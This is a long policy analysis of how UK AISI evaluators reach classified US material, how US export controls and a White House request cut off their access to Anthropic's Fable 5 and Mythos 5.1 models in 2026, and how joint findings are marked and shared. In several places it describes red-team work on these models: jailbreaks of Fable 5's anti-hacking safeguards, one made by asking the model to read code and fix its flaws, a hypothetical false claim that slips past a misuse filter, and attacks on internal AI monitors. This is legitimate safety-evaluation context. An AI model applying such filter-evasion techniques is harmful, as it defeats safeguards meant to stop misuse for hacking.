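The following case is invented. On a Monday, UK AISI learns that a developer will release a new model in 30 days. A Defense Department agency has written a Secret annex about software flaws that the model can exploit. A UK AISI evaluator with SC clearance wants to read it before the release so that she can warn British organisations. The agency is willing to host her but hasn't decided whether to disclose the annex.

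| Step | Time | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| State the need and get the host's letter | 1 working day (assumed) | The agency can start its disclosure review |
| British checks and security assurance | 5 working days | The disclosure review |
| Foreign disclosure decision | None published | The British checks and the visit request |
| US visit request | 30 working days, or 14 at short notice | The disclosure review and the room booking |
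| SCI access | Not needed for this annex | – |
| Room and escort | 1 working day (the Commerce figure, as a guide) | The visit request |

The five days for British checks come from the ministry's guidance, which is to submit requests for US visits 35 working days ahead so that they can be in the American system 30 working days before the visit. These figures are for defence and industry visits, and another office might handle UK AISI's requests faster or slower.

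The steps with a known or assumed time take 37 working days if done one after another. She would get to the annex on the Wednesday of the eighth week, three weeks after the release. Booking the room while the visit request is pending saves only one day. Starting the disclosure review early matters more, because the review has no published time limit and could otherwise add weeks.

American sources give shorter lead times. DCSA suggests that embassies submit requests for visits to contractors 21 working days ahead, while the Defense Security Cooperation University gives 30 days for visits to the department. Even with DCSA's figure and the room booked in parallel, she would be a week late. UK AISI should plan around the longer British figure, because a British office following the guidance may reject a later request.

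That leaves the short-notice route. The ministry asks for 14 days but doesn't specify whether these are working days. If they are working days and the British checks take another five, the request could clear on the Friday of the fourth week, and she could read the annex the following Monday, two days before the release. If they are calendar days, she could read it nearly a week earlier.

The short-notice route requires a letter from the host explaining why the visit can't wait. The system automatically rejects requests made fewer than 14 days before the visit unless they support a mission-critical operation and have the backing of a one-star officer in the British Defence Staff in the US. All these lead times are minimums, so meeting them doesn't guarantee an answer by the date of the visit.

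UK AISI may do better to ask the agency to send the annex to London through government channels instead of sending her. This would need the same disclosure decision but no visit approval. If a contractor had to send someone with the document, DCSA would want at least five working days' notice. On the first Monday, UK AISI should therefore ask whether the US has already cleared the annex for release to the UK and whether the agency could send it. The visit request should go in the same day in case the agency can't.

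### The journey from Washington to London

An American who wants to read British material follows much the same steps, but the British process is shorter. IVCO asks for 20 working days' notice of a visit to a defence site or cleared contractor, or ten in an emergency. The visitor's own security officer confirms the clearance, and the embassy in London forwards the request. The British authority responsible for the material then considers whether the visit is justified and advises on what the visitor may see.

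American guidance on the British lead time seems to be out of date. DCSA's *Instructions for United Kingdom (UK) Request for Visit (RFV) Form* tells US contractors to allow 35 calendar days for the British and five business days for DCSA. The instructions are undated and use the agency's former name, so Britain's own figure is probably better. DCSA advises contractors to email it for current lead times.

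Which American office handles the visit request depends on the traveller's employer. DCSA handles only contractors. Defense Department staff need a "country clearance" through the US embassy, normally with 30 days' notice. A CAISI official belongs to neither group and would have to ask Commerce's security office. On the British side, IVCO probably wouldn't process the visit, because UK AISI isn't a defence site. The two institutes would need to find out which offices would.

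New staff may have to wait for a final clearance. DCSA's *Outgoing International Visits* warns that foreign governments don't recognise interim clearances, so an American who does classified work at home on an interim clearance might be unable to read classified British material.

An American may not need this process for much of what they would want from UK AISI. British staff probably handle many developers' confidential reports as OFFICIAL or OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. All five countries belong to an industrial security group that lets the two sites' security staff arrange short visits at that level directly with each other. The arrangement is for industry, so it may not strictly cover UK AISI, but it suggests that British officials don't see such visits as a great risk. The American would still need the developer's permission.

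Anyone who plans to discuss American secrets in London also needs a US disclosure authorisation before leaving. This is easy to forget when the trip is for reading British documents, but a useful conversation about two sets of test results will usually require both sides to share information.

The ministry lists minimum lead times for British visitors of six weeks for Canada and Australia and four for New Zealand, and advises adding a week for its own checks. A British evaluator may therefore have to wait as long to visit Ottawa or Canberra as to visit Washington.

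### How requests fail

Most failures start well before the visit, but some don't show until the evaluator has crossed the Atlantic.

| What goes wrong | How it first shows |
|---|---|
| No US agency sponsors the visit | The answer comes back as "not sponsored" |
| The form gives her clearance as "SC" instead of "SECRET" | The visits office returns the form |
| The request misses the minimum notice | The system rejects it automatically |
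| The trip falls near the US year-end shutdown | The embassy accepts only mission-critical requests |
| The request gets stuck in Washington | Nobody in London hears anything |
| Another agency hasn't agreed to release its part of the annex | She gets a copy with pages missing, or no copy |
| The approval doesn't cover documents | Her host won't let her leave with her notes |
| The developer brings the release forward | The approved dates are now too late |

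The ban on abbreviations is probably a good thing, because an American could easily misread "SC". The US system also won't accept a PO box as a site's address, and it requires a zip code for every site. Such errors have delayed people before. In a November 2023 notice (UK Ministry of Defence, *Defence Equipment and Support Principal Security Advisor*), IVCO said it was rejecting incorrectly submitted requests. It blamed delays on severe staff shortages and a large number of short-notice requests. The current guidance doesn't repeat the warning about shortages.

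A lack of response is harder to interpret, because IVCO gets no updates once it has passed a request to the embassy and tells visitors to ask their hosts instead. The evaluator and her host should therefore agree on a date by which one of them will check the request's status, early enough to switch to the short-notice route.

Both countries allow amendments that add people to a request, but not ones that bring the visit forward, so amending the request won't help her if the release date moves earlier. If the developer might release early, UK AISI should request a range of dates that starts as soon as the lead time allows.

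## When nationality or the US government blocks a cleared reviewer

An evaluator from UK AISI can have the right clearance, an agreement that covers the exchange and an approved visit, and still be denied access to the model. US export rules may require the developer to get a licence before showing it to her because she isn't American, or the White House may ask the developer to temporarily withhold the model from her institute. The US government used export rules in June 2026 and a request in September, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that US officials asked what clearances the British testers held.

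### How export rules apply to people

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). The US Commerce Department runs the American controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It can require a licence for goods and for "technology", which means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

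A developer can export technology without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled design document to a British visitor, or describes it to her, US law treats this as an export to the United Kingdom, known as a deemed export. The rule excludes published information, so a developer can discuss a public safety report with anyone, but the unpublished design of a safeguard could fall under the rule if Commerce controls that kind of technology.

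Export law also defines foreigners differently from the clearance system. It treats permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum as Americans. A British researcher with a green card can therefore read controlled technology at a developer's office without a licence, though the US wouldn't give her a full security clearance. If she were on a work visa instead, she would count as foreign however long she had lived in the US.

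The Commerce Department classifies foreigners by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Someone born in Iran who later became a British citizen counts as British. A Chinese researcher working at UK AISI on a visa counts as Chinese, and if the institute shows her controlled American technology in London, US law treats that as a further export to China, although the rules exempt some releases to an organisation's regular staff. She and a British colleague could both hold a Security Check clearance but need different permissions. The State Department's separate rules for arms are stricter because they count every citizenship a person has ever held.

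UK AISI can't avoid this by assigning an American reviewer. Foreign governments and their agencies themselves count as foreign, so giving controlled technology to the institute in London is an export even if Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, opens the file.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the technology, the destination, the recipient and the intended use, and a lot of dual-use technology can go to Britain without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, no export controls applied to the use of Anthropic's models before June 2026. That is presumably why licences don't come up in the accounts of UK AISI's earlier tests.

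When an export does need a licence, a British clearance can't replace it. The US Commerce Department decides whether a particular technology may go to a particular recipient for a particular use, and it can refuse even if the British authorities trust the evaluator with secrets. The 1961 security agreement doesn't help her much, since it covers classified information and an unreleased commercial model is normally unclassified.

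Approval of a sponsored visit can replace a licence, but UK AISI usually arranges tests directly with developers and has no US sponsor. Some US rules, mainly those on arms, exempt certain cleared people. A clearance might also strengthen a licence application, as evidence that the evaluator would protect what she learned.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, UK AISI, the US government and several private organisations had helped to attack those safeguards before the launch. In thousands of hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

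UK AISI had come fairly close to a universal jailbreak. Davies posted that his team had a first jailbreak within a few hours of getting access. In two more days, the team extended it to some attacks in which the model took several steps by itself, and he called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos or Fable to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

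Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, mostly by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

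UK AISI's announcement probably did not cause the ban. Some observers suspected that it had, which would set a worrying precedent for any institute that publishes its findings. But SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal article saying that a jailbreak report from Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department, and Mayer Brown likewise writes that a US company took its concerns to senior officials.

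Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans. It told customers that this was the only way to be sure of complying, and Mayer Brown reports that the company couldn't block only foreigners at short notice. Sorting users by nationality is difficult because many people reach a model through their employer's software and never log in to Anthropic's site. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that an American company could make a deemed export if an internal tool automatically passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

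### Britain asks for an exemption

The British government started lobbying for an exemption almost at once. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) described Downing Street officials working through their contacts across the US administration, but they had achieved little by 15 June. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used the episode to argue for more British AI, saying that Britain's access had been cut off "not by us, but by a decision taken in another country".

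DW reported from the G7 summit in France that the US had rejected the British request. Earlier, one source had told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. An administration official had also told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", in a report that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted.

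City AM's account also offers a possible explanation for the refusal. Officials reportedly wanted Anthropic to take the models down altogether while they investigated the jailbreak, and they chose a ban on foreigners because it was a quick legal way to achieve that, not to single out Britain or Europe. If so, exempting Britain would have defeated the purpose, because the government was worried about the model's safeguards, which were no stronger for British users. City AM's sources are anonymous, but their account fits the official's remark to the Post that the US was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users worldwide.

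Membership of the Five Eyes made no visible difference. The directive had no known exemption for Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Carney blamed nobody for the situation but said Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify. The European Union also lost its access to Mythos, days after Anthropic had offered it, according to the foreign-policy institute Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

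The government lifted the ban in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said these were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

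### Whether UK AISI itself lost access

The directive almost certainly blocked UK AISI's access to the models, although neither government seems to have confirmed this. The licence requirement applied to UK AISI both because it is a foreign government body and because most of its staff are foreign. Anthropic had also switched the models off for all users. UK AISI might have had a testing connection separate from the one customers use, but the directive applied to that too.

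There are few direct statements about whether UK AISI lost access. Holly (2026), in *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal*, wrote that the directive would lock UK AISI out of Anthropic's leading models, but this is a student's opinion piece and gives no source. Chatham House's criticism of the policy is better evidence. It includes non-US AI safety institutes among those whose access the US was restricting, though it doesn't name the British one. Narayan's statement that the ban cut off "everyone in Britain" made no exception for his own institute.

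Some doubt remains because Commerce never published the letter. It may have contained an exemption that nobody reported, or Commerce may have quietly given Anthropic a licence to keep working with UK AISI.

If the institute did lose access, the damage was limited. It had already tested Fable's safeguards and could keep its results. The directive didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so UK AISI could presumably keep using the earlier Mythos Preview, which it had tested in April. It would have lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks. Regaining access to Mythos 5 could have taken longer, because at the start of July Anthropic was still working with the government on extending access to partners abroad.

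### Would a clearance have helped in June?

The second letter is the clearest evidence of whom the US was prepared to trust. Mayer Brown reports that the letter exempted the trusted partners' employees, both foreign and American, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The table shows what this meant for five people who might have wanted to use Mythos 5.

| Person | 12–26 June | 26–30 June |
|---|---|---|
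| American at a trusted US organisation | No licence needed, but Anthropic had withdrawn the model | Could use it |
| British employee of the same organisation | Anthropic needed a licence | Could use it |
| British employee of Anthropic | Anthropic needed a licence | Could use it |
| British evaluator at UK AISI with Developed Vetting | Anthropic needed a licence | Anthropic still needed a licence |
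| American evaluator at UK AISI | Anthropic needed a licence, because the institute is foreign | Anthropic still needed a licence |

As far as anyone has reported, a British engineer with no clearance at an American power company could use Mythos 5 from 26 June, while a British evaluator with the highest ordinary clearance in her country could not. The employer mattered and the clearance didn't. (The second letter isn't public either, so it may have set conditions about vetting that Mayer Brown doesn't mention.)

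Descriptions of the directive differ on whether it covered permanent residents of the United States. Mayer Brown describes it as covering foreign persons, a term that excludes permanent residents in export law, but Anthropic described it as covering foreign nationals, which in ordinary English includes them. Nobody had to settle the question, because Anthropic withdrew the models for all its users.

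A licence could have changed the outcome, because the directive allowed Anthropic to give foreigners access if it got permission first. In principle, Commerce could have licensed a small group of testers at UK AISI, and their clearances would have been useful evidence in the application. But Starmer reportedly asked for a much broader exemption covering British nationals and companies. It isn't clear whether anyone also asked for a licence for the testers alone. Officials who thought the model itself was unsafe might have refused that too, though they could hardly have objected that access would reveal the jailbreak to UK AISI, which already knew about it.

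### Doubts about the law

Several lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to do this. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and Just Security explains that the department has used such "is-informed" letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. But no previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

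Mayer Brown describes the two legal grounds Commerce gave. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities might pose such a risk. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the letter also applied to Britain and Canada.

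It is also uncertain whether a model counts as "technology". An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, would have controlled model weights, the numbers that are set in training and needed to run the model. But the June letter controlled the model itself. In export law, technology means information needed to make or use some other item, so Commerce should have been able to name that item. According to Mayer Brown, the letter didn't name one.

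The most important question for UK AISI is whether using a model over the internet is an export. An evaluator in London types a request, a computer in America runs the model, and only the answer goes back to London. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies relied on this advice, and it was still on the department's website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

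Most of UK AISI's testing needs no export licence if the old advice is right, although the institute might still need one to receive model weights or unpublished details of a safeguard. But if the June letter is right, Commerce can make any foreign login count as an export by writing to the developer.

Not everyone thought the government was wrong. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the government's reading: export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, it was prudent to stop the deemed exports first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against assuming that the courts would strike the directive down, because courts give the government a lot of leeway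 on national security. Commentators had made a similar prediction in March about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the label was still in force in June.

One customer, the legal technology company Legion, sued on 23 June to have the directive cancelled after its software developers in Canada lost access to the models, according to SC Media UK. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

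The critics seem to have the better argument on remote access, since the government had agreed with them for over a decade. But this would have done little to help an evaluator in June, because the directive bound Anthropic, and a developer that receives such a letter has to obey it or risk prosecution. Anthropic strongly disagreed but complied the same day.

### The executive order and the queue for new models

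The September dispute was about who should see a new model first, a question President Trump's executive order of 2 June had already addressed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the order's 30 days of US government access a "preview before the preview", because US agencies see the model before the outside partners who would normally get it early.

Sources differ on what the order's 30 days must come before, which affects when UK AISI can test a model. Chatham House describes them as a period before general release. If that is all the order asks for, British and American testers could work on the model at the same time. RUSI and the Federation of American Scientists describe them as a period before any other trusted partner gets the model, in which case UK AISI would have to wait for the Americans to finish. The White House's framework may settle the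 point, but it is unpublished, so UK AISI couldn't look it up.

The order of testing could decide whether UK AISI can test before release at all. Suppose a developer finishes a model 35 days before it wants to launch. If the two governments test in parallel, UK AISI could have all 35 days. If the US goes first and uses all of its 30 days, UK AISI gets five. A developer in a hurry might launch as soon as the US period ends, leaving UK AISI no time. UK AISI can work fast, but its safeguard tests in 2025 depended on going back and forth with developers over a much longer period.

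The order is voluntary, so developers could in theory refuse, but the export controls Commerce imposed in June showed why they might not want to. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) points out that Commerce imposed them even though Anthropic had given the government an early look at its model and worked with it to reduce the risks, and questions how voluntary the process is. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further, arguing that the directive amounted to the mandatory approval system that the order had disclaimed.

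OpenAI was more cautious at the end of June. It previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the government, released them at first only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who those partners were. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could get new models from both developers. The developers therefore had good reason to treat the White House's September request as more than a suggestion.

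### The hold on UK AISI in September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, which the Financial Times reported was a first for a major model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says comparable American organisations did get access and Anthropic hadn't publicly explained its decision. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration.

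An explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Trump and Burnham had met at the United Nations two days before Politico published the story.

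Anthropic seems to have complied with the request. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to add partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. OpenAI's position is less clear. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release, also in September, so the hold may have come too late for that model, or the US may already have finished its own review.

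The White House reversed the request in October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph's report of 11 October that UK AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), reported more cautiously that American developers could now share models early without coming into conflict with the administration. This leaves the choice with the developers, so UK AISI again depends on their goodwill.

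UK AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports, which is the usual measure of the hold. Anthropic had launched the model 40 days before the reversal, and the institute would normally have received it before launch. Butcher and Reuters do not mention whether Anthropic handed over Mythos 5.1 specifically after the reversal.

Anthropic may also have had its own reasons. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted the company to restrict the model, but dates the instruction to September, and Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1. Either the White House made its request earlier than Butcher's account suggests, or Anthropic held the model back before anyone asked.

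### The American argument and the British reply

A senior US official told Politico that the request was made because the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been US policy for every new frontier model.

The security reason is serious. A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start, and a government would want that time to repair its own systems. Each additional group with access also adds some risk of a leak. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, gave this worry some support in October, when he told the Guardian that AI companies couldn't stop a hostile state from stealing their models. But he was criticizing the companies' own security, which keeping UK AISI out would not improve.

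The argument also applies more strongly to ordinary users than to testers. UK AISI wants the model for testing, not for running British infrastructure, and it tells the developer what it finds, which should make American systems safer too. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If UK AISI can't start until CAISI finishes, the developer may learn of a serious flaw later than necessary.

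Britain's public reply was mild. After the Financial Times story, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told the trade publication ITPro that UK AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and mentioned the GPT-6 Astra test. The spokesperson also said the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. On this view, the head start the US wants is less valuable than it looks, because British and American organisations run much of the same software and an attack on one can spread to the other.

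The two positions are partly compatible. Britain could accept that the US goes first as long as UK AISI still gets enough time before release, and the American official spoke of sharing models with partners later. The positions conflict more over the remark about American companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any UK strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal is evidence against the stronger versions of this prediction, but it is the only reversal so far.

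### Would a clearance have helped in September?

A security clearance probably wouldn't have helped UK AISI's reviewers, because the White House's request named the institute and didn't distinguish among its staff. UK AISI already employs people from the intelligence agencies, at least some of whom must have held Developed Vetting, and that didn't exempt them or their colleagues. An export licence wouldn't have helped either, because the White House had asked the companies for a favour and hadn't imposed a licence requirement. A minister's lobbying seems to have ended the hold, though only the Telegraph's reporting connects the two.

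A clearance wouldn't address the American reasons either. It shows that a person can keep a secret, but it doesn't make American networks secure any sooner or change where Anthropic has its headquarters. If the official had said that the US feared British leaks, a promise to use only staff with Developed Vetting might have been a good answer. The two governments may have discussed that worry privately, but neither has mentioned it in public.

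A clearance could still have helped a British evaluator see US agencies' own findings about the models. The White House asked the developers to hold back their models, but no report suggests that it also told US agencies to stop sharing their findings with Britain. If the NSA had written a classified assessment of Mythos 5.1, a UK AISI evaluator with Developed Vetting could have asked to read it even without access to the model, while an uncleared colleague could not. She would have needed a foreign disclosure decision, and the officials responsible might have refused because of what the White House had asked of the developers.

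## Writing findings that partners and developers may read

An evaluator from UK AISI can help run an entire test and then not be allowed to read the report on it. Under US rules, a report takes the highest classification of anything in it, so one Secret paragraph makes the whole report Secret. One NOFORN paragraph bars foreign colleagues from the whole report. Similarly, a foreign country can receive the complete report only if every paragraph may go to that country. If one paragraph may go to the UK and Canada and another to the UK and Australia, only the UK can have the complete report.

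Writers often can't choose these markings. An American who paraphrases a classified source has to carry over its marking, even if the borrowed finding takes up only half a sentence. Unclassified facts can also become classified when combined. For example, a list of every power company that runs a vulnerable program may be much more sensitive than any single entry.

### A report in four paragraphs

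Suppose CAISI and UK AISI test an unreleased American model's hacking ability, with help from a US intelligence agency. The developer has agreed to show both institutes the details of its safeguards. Their invented report has four paragraphs:

- **Scores.** The model completed a simulated attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts. This is unclassified, and the developer has agreed to its publication.
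- **Safeguard.** A particular false claim gets requests past the developer's misuse filter. This is unclassified but company-confidential, so CAISI would probably handle it as Controlled Unclassified Information and UK AISI as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.
- **Software flaw.** The model found an unrepaired flaw in a program that both governments use. The marking is SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR.
- **Hacking group.** The model's method resembles one that the agency has watched a foreign group use. The marking is SECRET//NOFORN.

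The table shows who could read each paragraph if it were a separate document, assuming that everyone needs it for their work.

| Reader | Scores | Safeguard | Software flaw | Hacking group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI evaluator with a Secret clearance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK AISI evaluator with SC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK AISI evaluator with no clearance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Canadian evaluator with a Secret clearance | Yes | Only if the developer agrees | No | No |
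| Developer's engineer, a US citizen with a Secret clearance | Yes | Yes | Only if the US and UK authorise it | Only if the agency authorises it |
| Developer's engineer with no clearance | Yes | Yes, though a foreigner may need an export licence | No | No |

If the report is issued as a single document, all of it is SECRET//NOFORN. The British evaluator with SC can't read three paragraphs that she could have read separately, including any she wrote. The Canadian can't see scores that the developer was willing to publish, and the uncleared engineer doesn't find out that his filter has a gap. An American on UK AISI's staff couldn't receive the report for that job either, because that would mean giving it to the British government.

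### How to keep the report readable

Before they test anything, the institutes should agree on who needs the findings and what each reader will do with them, and they can list this in the test plan. If the main aim is to help the developer repair its filter, they can leave the agency's intelligence out of the main test and use it in a smaller, separate one. If Canada is likely to need details of the software flaw, they should ask at the outset for a marking that covers all five countries, which is probably easier than persuading someone to widen a British-only release later.

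Next, they should mark each paragraph. American rules already require this for classified documents, but British officials normally mark a document as a whole, so British authors may need a reminder. A paragraph takes the marking of its most sensitive sentence, so moving a sensitive clause into its own paragraph also helps. A disclosure officer can use the marks to see what can safely be released, but someone still has to make the shorter version, because a British reader can't be given a NOFORN file and told to skip the forbidden part.

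The sensitive detail should then go into annexes, in separate files. The invented report needs two, one on the software flaw and one on the hacking group, because a joint annex would be NOFORN and the British couldn't read about the flaw either. Without the annexes, the main report is only company-confidential. Its writers have to check that it contains no traces of them, since even an annex's title can reveal what an agency has been watching.

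Some readers will need the conclusion of an annex they can't see, so the authors should also write a releasable summary. Intelligence agencies routinely write these and call them "tearlines". Suppose the paragraph about the hacking group says, "Without help, the model carried out the method that this group has used against phone companies since March." A releasable version might say, "Without help, the model can carry out an attack that would work against many phone companies, which should install the June updates." The British can use this to warn their phone companies, but they can't tell from it that real attackers already use the method, so they may not treat the warning as urgent. The agency might agree to add that it considers the risk high, which would convey the urgency without revealing the reason.

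The agency has to approve the summary's wording because the finding came from its intelligence. The writers should ask for this approval while they are planning the test. The agency could agree in advance to share scores and types of attack with the British, but not the names of groups, much as the US and Britain approved whole military projects for release in 1950. This would avoid arguments over every sentence in the few weeks before a model's release.

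None of this helps much if the finding itself is secret. If the agency doesn't want anyone to know that the software flaw exists, rewording the finding won't make it releasable.

### Getting findings back to the developer

The developer's engineers need the findings most because they can change the model. Many have no clearance, and some are foreign nationals. The engineer who maintains the misuse filter needs the paragraph on safeguards within days, but doesn't need to know the name of a hacking group.

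The institutes should therefore write the developer a separate note with what an engineer needs to reproduce the problem. It would include the request that got past the filter, the model version, how often the request worked and how serious the testers think the problem is. Nearly all of this concerns the company's own product, so the company can normally circulate it under its own rules, subject to any export controls on what its foreign staff may see.

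Useful feedback is harder to give when the flaw appears only in response to a classified question. Suppose a nuclear weapons laboratory asks the model such a question and gets a correct answer. The laboratory can't send the question to the company's engineers, and the answer may be classified too. It can look for an unclassified question that triggers the same failure. If it can't find one, it may be able to tell the company only which subject the filter misses. The engineers can then make the filter stricter on that subject, but they can't check that the repair works, so the laboratory has to test the model again.

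A developer can also have a few employees cleared. With the government's authorisation and an approved place to keep the document, they could read the annex on the software flaw. But they couldn't explain it to uncleared colleagues, who would probably do most of the repair. The agency should therefore give the cleared employees at least one unclassified sentence they may repeat, such as an instruction to block a certain kind of request.

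The established practice in software security is to tell the company about a flaw first and publish after it has had time to fix it. In September 2025, UK AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explored how far this practice suits AI safeguards. UK AISI also publishes more general lessons, such as its July 2026 account of what it learned from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally. An ally with no access to any company's confidential report can still learn something from such work.

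### When two owners must consent

A sentence can contain both company secrets and government information, as in "The gap in the filter lets the model use the hacking group's method." Before a Canadian can read it, the developer must agree to reveal the gap and the agency must agree to reveal the method, and neither can consent for the other. An American official who shared the sentence without the developer's consent might be committing a crime, because the Trade Secrets Act bars federal employees from disclosing companies' secrets without legal authority.

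The developer also can't approve a sentence it isn't allowed to read. CAISI can usually solve this by splitting the sentence in two and sending each owner only its half. Canada might then get the half about the filter in a week and wait months for the half about the hacking group.

The institutes would save time by getting the developer's consent to share findings as part of the original testing agreement. The developer could let them share findings about dangerous abilities with named allies but require them to ask again before sharing safeguard details. Without that consent, UK AISI would have to ask the developer about every new reader, even at its Australian counterpart, with which it agreed in May 2026 to share research findings.

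The agreement should also limit what the developer can object to. The developer has good reason to remove a description of how its filter works, but if it can veto the whole text, it could suppress a result merely because the result is embarrassing.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models try to exploit 41 flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached that outcome for an average of 20 flaws. In the simulated 32-step attack that UK AISI also used to test Mythos, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for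 the American models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes gave far more detail about the Chinese model than about the American ones, whose results they averaged without naming the models. Shen (2026) reports that average as 76.2% in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Outsiders can run ExploitBench on Kimi K3 themselves, but they would struggle to reproduce the American figure even if they guessed the models, because the institutes had switched off safeguards that remain on in the public versions. The average is enough to conclude that Kimi K3 was well behind, but not to tell whether one American model was far ahead of the rest.

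The institutes didn't explain why they left out the names. The developers may have made anonymity a condition of access, or the US government may not have wanted to publicize which American model is best at hacking. The two institutes named Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 when they published joint tests of them in late 2024, and UK AISI still names models in its own reports, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A joint report may include only what the more cautious partner will accept.

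The Kimi K3 evaluation discloses the weak points in its evidence. The model's overall cyber rating was based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings drew on more tasks, and the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the evaluators could run. Such caveats are especially useful to readers who can't see all the data.

But Kimi K3 was an easy subject for a joint report. The assessment mentions no classified material, and the institutes didn't need to reveal any of Moonshot's secrets, so its publication isn't much evidence that they could publish a similar report on an unreleased American model if the assessment had a classified annex.

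### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

The evidence was much more sensitive in December. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some internet cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

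Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that Britain had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, but wouldn't say which ones. He said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". An official bound by originator control would have to answer in much the same way, though Whitehouse didn't mention the rule.

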